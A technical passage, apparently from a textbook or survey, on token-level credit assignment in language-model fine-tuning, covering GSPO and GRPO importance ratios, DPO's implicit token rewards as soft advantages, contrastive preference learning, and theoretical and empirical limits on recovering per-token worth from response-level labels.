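where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. In the example with 1,000 tokens that each became 1% more likely, $s_i$ is 1.01 instead of 21,000. This is not the exact correction either, but it is stable. GSPO weights all tokens in a response by the same $s_i$, and if $s_i$ moves too far from 1 in the desired direction, it drops the whole response from the update.

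The Qwen team compared GSPO with a tuned version of GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics and programming benchmarks. GSPO trained more efficiently even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens through clipping. The team took this as a sign that GRPO's token-level estimates are noisy, and later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

Part of GSPO's benefit is specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks that the Qwen model used for the same text were different, which made the probability ratios of single tokens fluctuate widely. GRPO needed a workaround called Routing Replay, which reuses the earlier selection of subnetworks during training. GSPO didn't need it, because the probability of a whole response changes much less than that of a single token.

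Five months later, a paper with the same lead author gave a defense of token-level ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, the exact correction for the response is close to a sum:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

Token-level ratios $1+\delta_t$ produce the gradient of the sum $1+\sum_t\delta_t$. Optimizing token by token therefore approximates the objective for whole responses, as long as the model being trained stays close to the one that generated the samples. For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t=0.0001$, the product $\prod_t(1+\delta_t)$ is 1.105 and the sum is 1.1. With $\delta_t=0.01$, the approximation fails because the product is about 21,000 and the sum is 11.

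The experiments, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, support this. When the team used each batch for a single update, REINFORCE with a group baseline and token-level ratios was the most stable method. Even then, training collapsed quickly without the ratios, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered performance. When the team split larger batches into several updates, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable.

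The December study didn't test whole-response clipping, so it doesn't show whether token-level or response-level ratios work better on old samples. But it weakens the argument that the units of reward and optimization must match, since a token-level method can optimize a response-level reward if the samples are fresh. Developers have little reason to prefer GSPO if they update once per batch, but more if they reuse batches heavily on a mixture-of-experts model.

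Work from 2026 has not converged on either token-level or sequence-level ratios. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) lists four later variants of GRPO that keep token-level ratios. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines the two kinds because token ratios vary too much in long responses. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit without distinguishing its parts, and divides responses into segments instead. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook notes that sequence-level ratios may matter most for very large mixture-of-experts models and bring less benefit in small academic experiments.

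This dispute is about how to correct for old samples and has little to do with credit assignment. GRPO and GSPO both start by giving every token in a response the same advantage. The Qwen team also published a version of GSPO that accepts a different advantage for each token, but it is identical to the original when the advantages are equal. To set different advantages, a developer needs a source of token-level credit, such as sampled continuations or a method that replaces the single final reward with rewards along the way. The December study excluded value networks because the team found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones by a general and scalable method.

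## Does direct preference optimization learn a value for each token?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does learn a value for each token, in one sense. It needs no separate reward model, and the trained model's probabilities give each token a credit that is mathematically an advantage. With enough data, however, these credits depend only on the scores of whole responses, and they may not match the annotator's reasons for preferring one response.

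### DPO with the whole response as one action

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treated writing a response as a contextual bandit problem. The usual objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty, then has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

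The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score. The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Putting this into the objective for one prompt leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

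The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels. DPO puts the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes

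$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the loss of an explicit reward model with a different score in it. The new score, $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio, is the implicit reward. Training needs only the probabilities that two models give to two existing responses, so it involves no sampling.

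Small changes in the probability of each token add up in this score. The 2023 paper uses $\beta=0.1$ by default. At that setting, if training makes every token of a 100-token chosen response 5% more likely and every token of a 100-token rejected response 5% less likely, the implicit rewards differ by 1, and the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred rises from 50% to 73%.

### The same loss from a series of token decisions

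Nothing in that derivation refers to tokens. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) obtained the same loss from the token-level decision process, in which any token may earn a reward. When the policy pays a penalty at each token for leaving the reference model, soft values take the place of ordinary ones:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1}),\qquad V(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,e^{Q(s_t,a)/\beta}.$$

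Terminal states have a value of 0. These two formulas make up the soft Bellman equation. The first has the same form as for ordinary values. The second computes the value of a prefix as a kind of average over the possible next tokens that gives extra weight to better tokens. The ordinary optimal value uses the maximum instead.

At each prefix, the best policy has the same form as in the bandit derivation:

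$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,e^{(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the implicit reward of a single token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The token's credit is therefore its reward plus the change in soft value. This sum is both a soft advantage and a shaped reward whose potential is the soft value.

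When we add up the credits of a complete response, the soft values of all the intermediate prefixes cancel:

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(y)-V(x).$$

Both responses share the prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels in the comparison, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. In fact, $V(x)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the resulting loss is identical to the DPO loss. Adopting the token-level view therefore requires no change to the training code.

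The 2024 paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function". A model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If we move the reference term $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into $Q$, as Rafailov and colleagues do, then $\beta$ times the logits of an optimal policy fits the definition of a soft Q-function. The probabilities don't determine one constant per prefix, because adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change them. This constant doesn't affect the credits, which are computed from the probabilities.

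### Soft values in the two-token language

In the language with tokens a and b, the grader gave 2 points to aa, 0 to ab, and 1 each to ba and bb. Suppose the reference model picks both tokens by coin toss and $\beta$ is 1. The soft values are

$$V(\mathrm{a})=\log\frac{e^2+e^0}{2}=1.434,\qquad V(\mathrm{b})=\log\frac{e^1+e^1}{2}=1,\qquad V(x)=\log\frac{e^{1.434}+e^{1}}{2}=1.240.$$

Opening with `a` raises the soft value from 1.240 to 1.434, so that token gets a credit of 0.194. A second `a` then gets 2 − 1.434 = 0.566, while a `b` in that position gets −1.434. An opening `b` gets −0.240, and either token after it gets 0.

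| Response | Score | Probability under the best policy | Credit of first token | Credit of second token | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 53.4% | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| ab | 0 | 7.2% | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| ba | 1 | 19.7% | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| bb | 1 | 19.7% | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

Every sum is the score minus 1.240, so the predicted choices are the same as with the grader's rewards.

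These credits differ from ordinary optimal advantages, which were 0 for opening with a and −1 for opening with b. Soft advantages can be positive because they compare a token with a soft average over the alternatives instead of the best one. The two get closer as the penalty weakens. At $\beta=0.1$, the credit is 0.07 for opening with a and −0.86 for opening with b.

The credits also depend on the reference model. Suppose it still chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability for the first token but, after an opening *a*, writes a second *a* only 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the soft value after *a* drops to 0.494, and the value at the prompt drops to 0.779. Opening with *a* now gets a credit of −0.285 and opening with *b* gets +0.221, although the grader's scores haven't changed. To reach the best response reliably after an opening *a*, the policy must depart sharply from the reference model,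 which incurs a large penalty. With a weaker penalty ($\beta=0.1$), opening with *a* is again the better choice.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The central result of the 2024 paper, its Theorem 1, concerns families of token rewards that differ only by shaping and therefore predict the same choices. For any reference model and any positive $\beta$, each such family contains a reward of the form

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

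for some policy $\pi$.

This result assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, that both responses start from the same prompt, and that both end in terminal states with a value of 0. The reference model must also give every possible token a nonzero probability, or the ratio would be undefined. Ordinary chat comparisons meet the conditions on starting and ending points, for the same reasons that partial return and regret agree in those comparisons.

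The proof rests on a lemma that matches each reward function with exactly one soft Q-function. Suppose two different rewards had the same Q-function. Working backward from the ends of the responses, we would reach a first token where the rewards differ. The rewards for all later tokens are the same, so the prefix ending in that token has the same value under both. The two Q-values at that token must therefore differ, which contradicts the assumption. The argument depends on the fact that text is generated only by appending tokens, so it can never return to an earlier prefix.

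Rafailov and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that DPO can represent any dense reward, meaning a reward given at many tokens, but this is true only up to shaping. For example, DPO can't represent the grader's own rewards in the two-token language. After an opening a, those rewards are 2 for a second a and 0 for b. With a coin-tossing reference model and $\beta=1$, a credit of 2 would require the second a to have a probability of $0.5\times e^2$, or about 3.7. DPO instead represents the shaped rewards, which are 0.566 for a and −1.434 for b.

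This restriction is harmless for choosing a policy because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A DPO model can sample from its own probabilities without further reinforcement learning. But we can't tell from the credits where in the response the annotator's reward arose.

### The same loss from regret

The token-level derivation above assumed that people judge by partial return. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, had already started from the regret model and arrived at nearly the same place. In their basic setting there is no reference model. The policy earns a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, and the optimal advantage is then proportional to the log of the optimal policy's probability:

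$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) replaces each advantage in the regret score with $\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and fits the policy directly to people's choices. It learns no reward or value function.

An appendix to the paper derives DPO as the one-step case, where the whole response is a single action with advantage $r(x,y)-V^*(x)$. The prompt's value, $V^*(x)$, cancels when two responses are compared, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on rewards. Adding a reference model then gives DPO. Hejna and colleagues also give a multi-step version with a reference model, whose score is a sum of log ratios. Without discounting, that sum is the DPO score when the comparison is between two complete responses to one prompt.

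The DPO loss is therefore the same whether annotators judge by return or by regret.

Hejna and colleagues built CPL for segments on which the two scores can differ. They tested it on six simulated robot manipulation tasks, comparing segments of 64 steps and generating the labels from an estimate of regret. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learned a reward function and then ran reinforcement learning. When working from images, CPL also ran 1.6 times as fast as that method, with less than a quarter of the parameters. Because the labels were generated from regret, these results show that CPL works if people judge by regret, but the experiments did not test whether people do.

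CPL had mixed results when trained on a few hundred real human choices about simulated walking and hopping. It outscored the reward-learning method 109 to 89 on one dataset but scored lower on another, 48 to 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the second dataset didn't follow regret, because one person had made them according to rules fixed in advance.

### Every language model has such credits

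The credits of any language model are advantages for some reward, whether or not the model was trained with DPO. So the fact that a DPO model's credits are always advantages doesn't show that the model learned which tokens mattered.

Take a model with random weights and define the reward of each token as $\beta$ times its log ratio to the reference model. At every prefix, the soft value is then

$$\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0,$$

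and the random model is already the best policy for this reward. Hejna and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for CPL. They call an advantage function consistent if it is the optimal advantage for some reward, and they show that CPL learns a consistent one however little data it has.

The credits of a model that DPO has trained on reversed or random labels also satisfy every equation above. Fitting the original labels makes the *sums* of the credits predict people's choices. How a sum divides among tokens follows from the requirement that the probabilities at each prefix add up to 1.

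For whole responses, the 2023 paper states this as a uniqueness result. When sets of scores for a prompt differ only by a constant, DPO selects the set that makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1. At the token level, the same requirement applies at every prefix and selects one placement of credit from the shaped alternatives.

With unlimited comparisons, the selected placement depends only on whole-response scores, the reference model and $\beta$. The scores determine the four probabilities in the table's third column. Responses that open with a have a total probability of 60.7% under the best policy and 50% under the reference model. The log of the ratio between these probabilities is 0.194, calculated without any information about single tokens.

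The credits still have a definite meaning. For a prefix $s$, consider the full responses that the reference model would write from there, and take a soft average of their final scores:

$$F(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

A token's credit is the change in $F$ when the model writes it. The credit is positive if the reference model tends to produce better responses from the new prefix than from the old one.

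An annotator's reasons can concern different tokens from the ones that receive the credit. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Sydney" into "Syd" and "ney", and the reference model always follows "Syd" with "ney". Then "Syd" gets the whole penalty for the wrong capital and "ney" gets 0, although the annotator objects to the whole name. Likewise, a harmless opening phrase would get negative credit if the reference model usually made a mistake after it.

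Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), whose method *Se-DPO* gives tokens different weights during DPO training, accept that credit can be divided among tokens in more than one way. They treat the log ratio as a convention, useful because anyone with the same two models will compute the same credits. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applies the same parameterization to outcomes of whole solutions and gets a reward model for single steps with no extra training. Whether such credits correspond to actual mistakes is an empirical question, and Rafailov and colleagues offered only a few colored examples, in which the tokens of planted errors stood out.

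### How equal pushes produce unequal credits

DPO's training signal makes no distinction between the tokens of a response. For each pair, the gradient raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a single weight for the pair:

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as it gets the pair right. Without this weight, the 2023 paper reports, the model can degenerate. Every token of the chosen response gets the same push upward, much as GRPO gives all of a response's tokens the same advantage.

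As with REINFORCE, the credits are unequal because many responses share tokens. Suppose training in the two-token language starts from the coin-tossing model, and every pair of different responses comes up equally often. The first step then changes only the probabilities of the token after an opening *a*.

The opening token's probabilities change only because the second token's probabilities can't fit all the comparisons on their own. If a stayed at 50% as the opening token, the best second-token probabilities from the table would give aa a lead of 0.566 over ba, and ba a lead of 1.434 over ab, when both leads should be 1. Raising a's opening probability increases the first lead and decreases the second, and both equal 1 at 60.7%.

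### When the data leave the credits open

This balancing requires comparisons that cover the possible responses, but real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt. If the only pairs in the two-token language were `aa` against `ab`, the opening `a` would cancel from every comparison, and a model would fit equally well whether it opened with `a` 1% or 99% of the time.

Hejna and colleagues give a similar example with three possible actions. The data include comparisons between only the first two, and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits these data perfectly, but so does one with 10%, 10% and 80%, which mostly takes the action missing from the data. CPL therefore adds a term that favors actions in the dataset. DPO usually starts training at the reference model, which makes extreme solutions less likely, but its loss doesn't rule them out.

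In a real language model, then, the credits depend heavily on how the network generalizes from the responses it has seen. They also change during ordinary DPO training. Zhao and colleagues tracked tokens' implicit rewards and found that the tokens with the largest values early in training overlapped only partly with those at the end. The equations above describe the best policy, which a model in the middle of training hasn't reached.

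There is another reason to expect the credits to be harder to learn than a score for the whole response. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe DPO as fitting a "local" reward model, which scores a response by summing token terms. An explicit reward model is "global" and scores the finished response as a whole. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy provided that both kinds of model can express the same scores, that the optimization is exact, and that the language model can represent the best policy.

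Training that samples new responses and scores them with a reward model often does better than DPO. Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations and found the most support for the idea that judging a response is simpler than writing one. An explicit reward model only has to recognize a good finished response, while a DPO model has to encode, at every prefix, which tokens lead to one. If they are right, a limited dataset could produce decent response-level scores but poor token credits.

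### Searching for likely responses

The token-level view makes a practical prediction about search. Some systems improve their output by looking ahead over several possible continuations, guided by a reward model and a separate value network. For a perfectly trained DPO model, the extra networks would be unnecessary, because

$$\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=R(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-V(x).$$

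The last term depends only on the prompt, so the most probable response is the one with the best combination of score and plausibility under the reference model. A similar equation holds for partial responses, with the value of the prefix added to the rewards so far.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable prefixes at each step. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three settings of $\beta$. On 256 held-out prompts, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, about as much as other researchers had gained from search with a trained value function.

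With more than five beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. The paper interprets this as over-optimization, in which a wider search finds responses that score highly because of errors in the learned reward. This fits the view of likelihood as a reward, but it also means that the learned values were unreliable on unfamiliar text.

The gain from five beams is weaker evidence about token credits. The equation above concerns whole responses, so it also follows from the bandit derivation. Beam search can also improve text from models trained without preference labels, so the natural control would be to run the same search on the reference model.

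A developer can also use the credits to steer a large model with a small one. The developer multiplies the large model's probability for each next token by a power of the ratio between the probabilities that the small model gives that token after and before tuning. If the log of that ratio is a soft advantage, this favors tokens in proportion to their estimated benefit under the small model. Rafailov and colleagues offer this to explain why an existing technique works, but they don't report a new experiment to test it.

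### Why chosen responses can become less likely

Developers noticed that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses often fall during DPO training, even though the loss appears to make chosen responses more probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, which still grows.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) explain why a fall is to be expected. Average the implicit reward over tokens that the reference model would write at some prefix:

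$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Because a divergence is never negative, the average is 0 at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and must be below 0 once they differ. In the two-token language, the four sums of credits average −0.240.

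This alone doesn't force down the implicit reward of the chosen responses. If every pair of different responses in that language appears equally often, the chosen ones average about +0.04. But developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, and their average implicit reward has to fall.

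The paper's training curves are consistent with this account. With prior fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of chosen summaries stayed above zero.

The explanation doesn't depend on treating tokens as actions, since the same identity holds for whole responses. It also doesn't determine how far the probabilities will fall or which responses will gain the probability that the dataset's responses lose. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this probability may go to responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting. In the three-action example, this corresponds to the policy that gives 80% probability to the action nobody judged.

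## Can the worth of each token be recovered from response-level labels?

The worth of each token can be only partly recovered from response-level labels. Choices between whole responses can't show where in a response the annotator's reward arose, but a model can choose good tokens without that information. It only needs an estimate of how well responses turn out after each token. In some sequential problems, a model can learn this from labels on whole trajectories almost as efficiently as from rewards for single steps, but most of that benefit is lost with text. There is little direct evidence on the token credits of trained models, and related experiments suggest that the credits depend heavily on exact wording.

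### Learning from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much more data a learner needs with outcome supervision than with process supervision. Both kinds of data show the same behavior, but process supervision includes the reward for every step, while outcome supervision includes only the total reward.

One method for outcome data starts with a family $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and picks the candidate whose summed step rewards best match the observed totals. This candidate may put the rewards at the wrong steps, since many placements add up to the same totals.

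The guarantee therefore concerns policies instead of steps. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total that a policy $\pi$ can expect to earn, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimate that the learned rewards give. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, Theorem 1 bounds the error with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, and $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover the behavior of $\pi$. Halving the error takes four times as much data, as it usually does with step rewards. Seeing only totals multiplies the data needed by at most a fixed power of the length $H$.

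Theorem 4 extends this to comparisons. The learner is given only the winner of each pair of trajectories, and people are assumed to choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The bound keeps its form but gains a factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. That factor is about 109 for a maximum of 2 and about 110,000 for a maximum of 5. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every time, so the choices carry little information about the size of the gap. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential growth as inherent to the Bradley-Terry model.

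Theorem 5 gives a similar bound for DPO. It assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the family of policies includes the best one, and that there is a limit on how far any policy in the family can move a trajectory's probability from the reference model's.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards work better than total rewards in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the totals. Whether this conclusion applies to language models depends on the coverage term.

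### Why coverage is harder for text

Coverage compares how often the policy of interest does something with how often the policy that produced the data does it. State-action coverage looks at single decisions, and trajectory coverage at complete runs:

$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)}{P_{\text{data}}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\text{data}}(\tau)}.$$

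A small number means good coverage. Suppose a game has 20 left-or-right moves, the data come from a player who tosses a fair coin for each move, and the policy of interest always goes left. The coin-tossing player goes left 20 times in a row about once in a million games, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about 1,050,000. But if the state is only the number of moves made so far, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is only 2, because the player goes left half the time at every move.

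A naive reading of earlier bounds for learning from preferences implies that the amount of data needed depends on trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues' theorems use state-action coverage instead, and in this game the two differ by a factor of about 500,000.

The proof works because different routes can lead to the same state. Suppose the learned rewards add up to 1 point too much along one route to a state and 1 point too little along another. The same continuations follow both routes, and an error in the later rewards can't cancel both +1 and −1. Some of the predicted totals must therefore be wrong, and this will show in the data. If a state appears often in the data, the total error before it must be nearly the same on every route.

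Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix of a text. If the 20 moves are tokens, the state before the last move contains the other 19, and only one response in a million reaches that state and then goes left. State-action coverage is then as bad as trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures essentially coincide in the token-level setting, because the last state contains the whole text. They expect the gain in problems such as robotics, where many histories can lead to the same position.

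For a language model, then, the theorems improve little on the older bounds. They are upper bounds on the error, so they don't show that learning must fail. Training with a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, which helps if the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. In the two-token language with $\beta=1$, the best policy generates aa 53.4% of the time and the reference model 25%, so the largest ratio between their probabilities is about 2.1. With a weaker penalty, if scores span 2 points and good responses are rare enough, the ratio can be up to $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta=0.1$.

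### How quickly the trace of a mistake fades

Grouping prefixes by meaning can bring back shared states, because two derivations that reach the same equation in different words then count as one state. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) does this and finds a different obstacle. Adding a token to a prefix is deterministic, but movement between meanings is random, because a model can continue the same argument in many ways. A sound step and a flawed one may lead to similar arguments a few steps later, for instance if the model corrects the error. The final outcome then carries less information about which step the model took.

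To measure this, let $p_0$ be the chance of final success after a sound step and $p_1$ the chance after a flawed one. The $\chi^2$ divergence between the two outcomes is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(p_0-p_1)^2}{p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a share $\eta<1$ of the divergence. If it is $\Delta^2$ right after step $t$, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left at the end. To tell the sound step from the flawed one, with false alarms and misses adding up to at most $\epsilon$, a learner needs at least

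$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

final outcomes. For $\eta=0.9$, $\Delta^2=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 1,600 outcomes for a step 50 steps from the end and about 305,000 for one 100 steps from the end.

With $n$ outcomes, steps become impossible to judge at a distance of roughly $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$, which Emadi calls the critical horizon. For a million outcomes and the values above, the horizon is about 110 steps. It falls to 32 if each step preserves only 70% of the divergence. Doubling the data at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps.

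This is consistent with the theorems of Jia and colleagues. Their near-equivalence between totals and step rewards doesn't apply because, as Emadi notes, coverage grows exponentially with length in this setting.

The lower bound is less discouraging for training than it first appears, because a step that leaves little trace in the response-level labels also has little effect on success. In the example with a horizon of 110 steps, a flaw that far from the end changes the success rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Missing it matters little to a developer who only wants correct answers, but more to someone who wants every step of a proof to be valid, even when later steps make up for an invalid one.

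The horizon also depends strongly on $\eta$, which varies between tasks. If a model never repairs a mistake and each later step has a 1% chance of introducing a new one, $\eta$ is 0.99, and the same million outcomes give a horizon of about 1,145 steps.

Emadi uses signal decay to explain why the value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined in PPO training performed poorly. It may explain why those networks failed to distinguish early steps from one another. But their errors grew toward the end of solutions, where the evidence should be clearest under signal decay, so something else must have caused those later errors.

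### Scores for unfinished responses

The training loss of an explicit reward model contains only the scores of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such a model can fit the data perfectly while giving prefixes arbitrary scores. In their extreme example, the score stays at zero until the last token and then jumps to the correct value. With this reward model, methods that use prefix scores to steer a model as it writes could change only the last token.

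A real network won't assign prefix scores at random. It processes a prefix much as it would a short response, so it may give a promising opening a low score for being incomplete, and nothing in the training corrects this.

Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes directly. For each length $i$, they treat the first $i$ tokens of the chosen response as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of the rejected one. The two openings in a pair may be equally good, but training averages over many pairs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that a response from the dataset with the first opening beats one with the second.

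These scores reflect how the dataset's writers usually continue, which may be far from the best continuation. Suppose the writer of the responses in the two-token language chose each token by tossing a fair coin. Responses that open with `a` would then be `aa` or `ab` equally often. Against a response that opens with `b`, `aa` wins about 73% of the time and `ab` about 27%, so the average is 50%. The prefixes `a` and `b` therefore get equal scores, although only `a` can lead to the best response.

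### What DPO's token credits look like

DPO's loss includes a term for every token, and with enough data it determines how credit is divided among the tokens. We have to examine trained models to find out whether real datasets are enough.

The best-known example comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who used a Pythia model for summarizing Reddit posts. One poster had named a salary range of 38k to 45k in a job interview and was offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and colored each token by its credit. Both errors stood out, while the credits of the other tokens changed little. The second error was visible even though it came after the first, so the model had not simply given lower credit to every token after a mistake.

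Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study. The planted errors were also obvious. Token-level credits can be computed for any fine-tuned model, so a useful control would be to color the same summaries using credits from a model trained on shuffled labels.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, drew a less favorable conclusion from a similar picture. Their prompt, from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, asks the model to sort five numbers in descending order and then give the first number in the sorted list. DPO gave nearly uniform credit to the tokens of both responses. It gave lower credit to a few wrong tokens, such as "13", but missed subtler differences.

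This example is also a single pair, and Jiang and colleagues used it to show the benefits of their own method, DPO-BMC. In that method, GPT-4 edits the rejected response into a good one, and training puts extra weight on the tokens that differ. Phrases such as "descending order" stood out in the resulting credits, which is unsurprising given that weighting.

Their measurements on whole responses are more informative. The implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in 72.2% of held-out pairs with DPO and 73.6% with DPO-BMC. If the displayed pair is typical, a model can rank responses fairly well even when its credits barely differ between tokens, so ranking accuracy is a poor test of token credit.

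Jiang and colleagues also found that when a mistake spanned several tokens, the model during training gave the first token a low probability and the later ones much higher probabilities, since they follow naturally once the mistake has begun. This fits the earlier example of "Sydney", in which "Syd" receives the whole penalty and "ney" none.

The only systematic measurements come from the Se-DPO study. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples and recorded the token credits for 200 examples at 15 points during training. They then selected the 20% of tokens with the largest credits, positive or negative. The early and late selections overlapped by 56%, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so the early credits predict the final ones, but nearly half of the top tokens changed.

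Token credits also tended to fluctuate more in the second half of training at positions where the reference model had more uncertainty about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). A large credit may therefore reflect a real preference, or just a position where small changes to the model move the probabilities a lot.

Other researchers had noticed that DPO gives large credits to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is noise from early training, because the ranking of tokens stabilizes during training. But they measured this by comparing each checkpoint with the final one, and later checkpoints are bound to be more similar to it. A stable ranking could also still give the most credit to the wrong tokens.

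Se-DPO uses the credits to weight tokens during training, so its results indirectly test whether the credits are useful. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO won 40.8% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The win rate rose to 41.2% with weights computed once, early in training, and to 50.6% when a small added network kept updating the weights from the credits and the reference model's uncertainty. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, the updated weights lowered the average rating from 8.2 to 6.9. The credits apparently contain useful information, but we can't tell from these scores whether it is the worth of each token.

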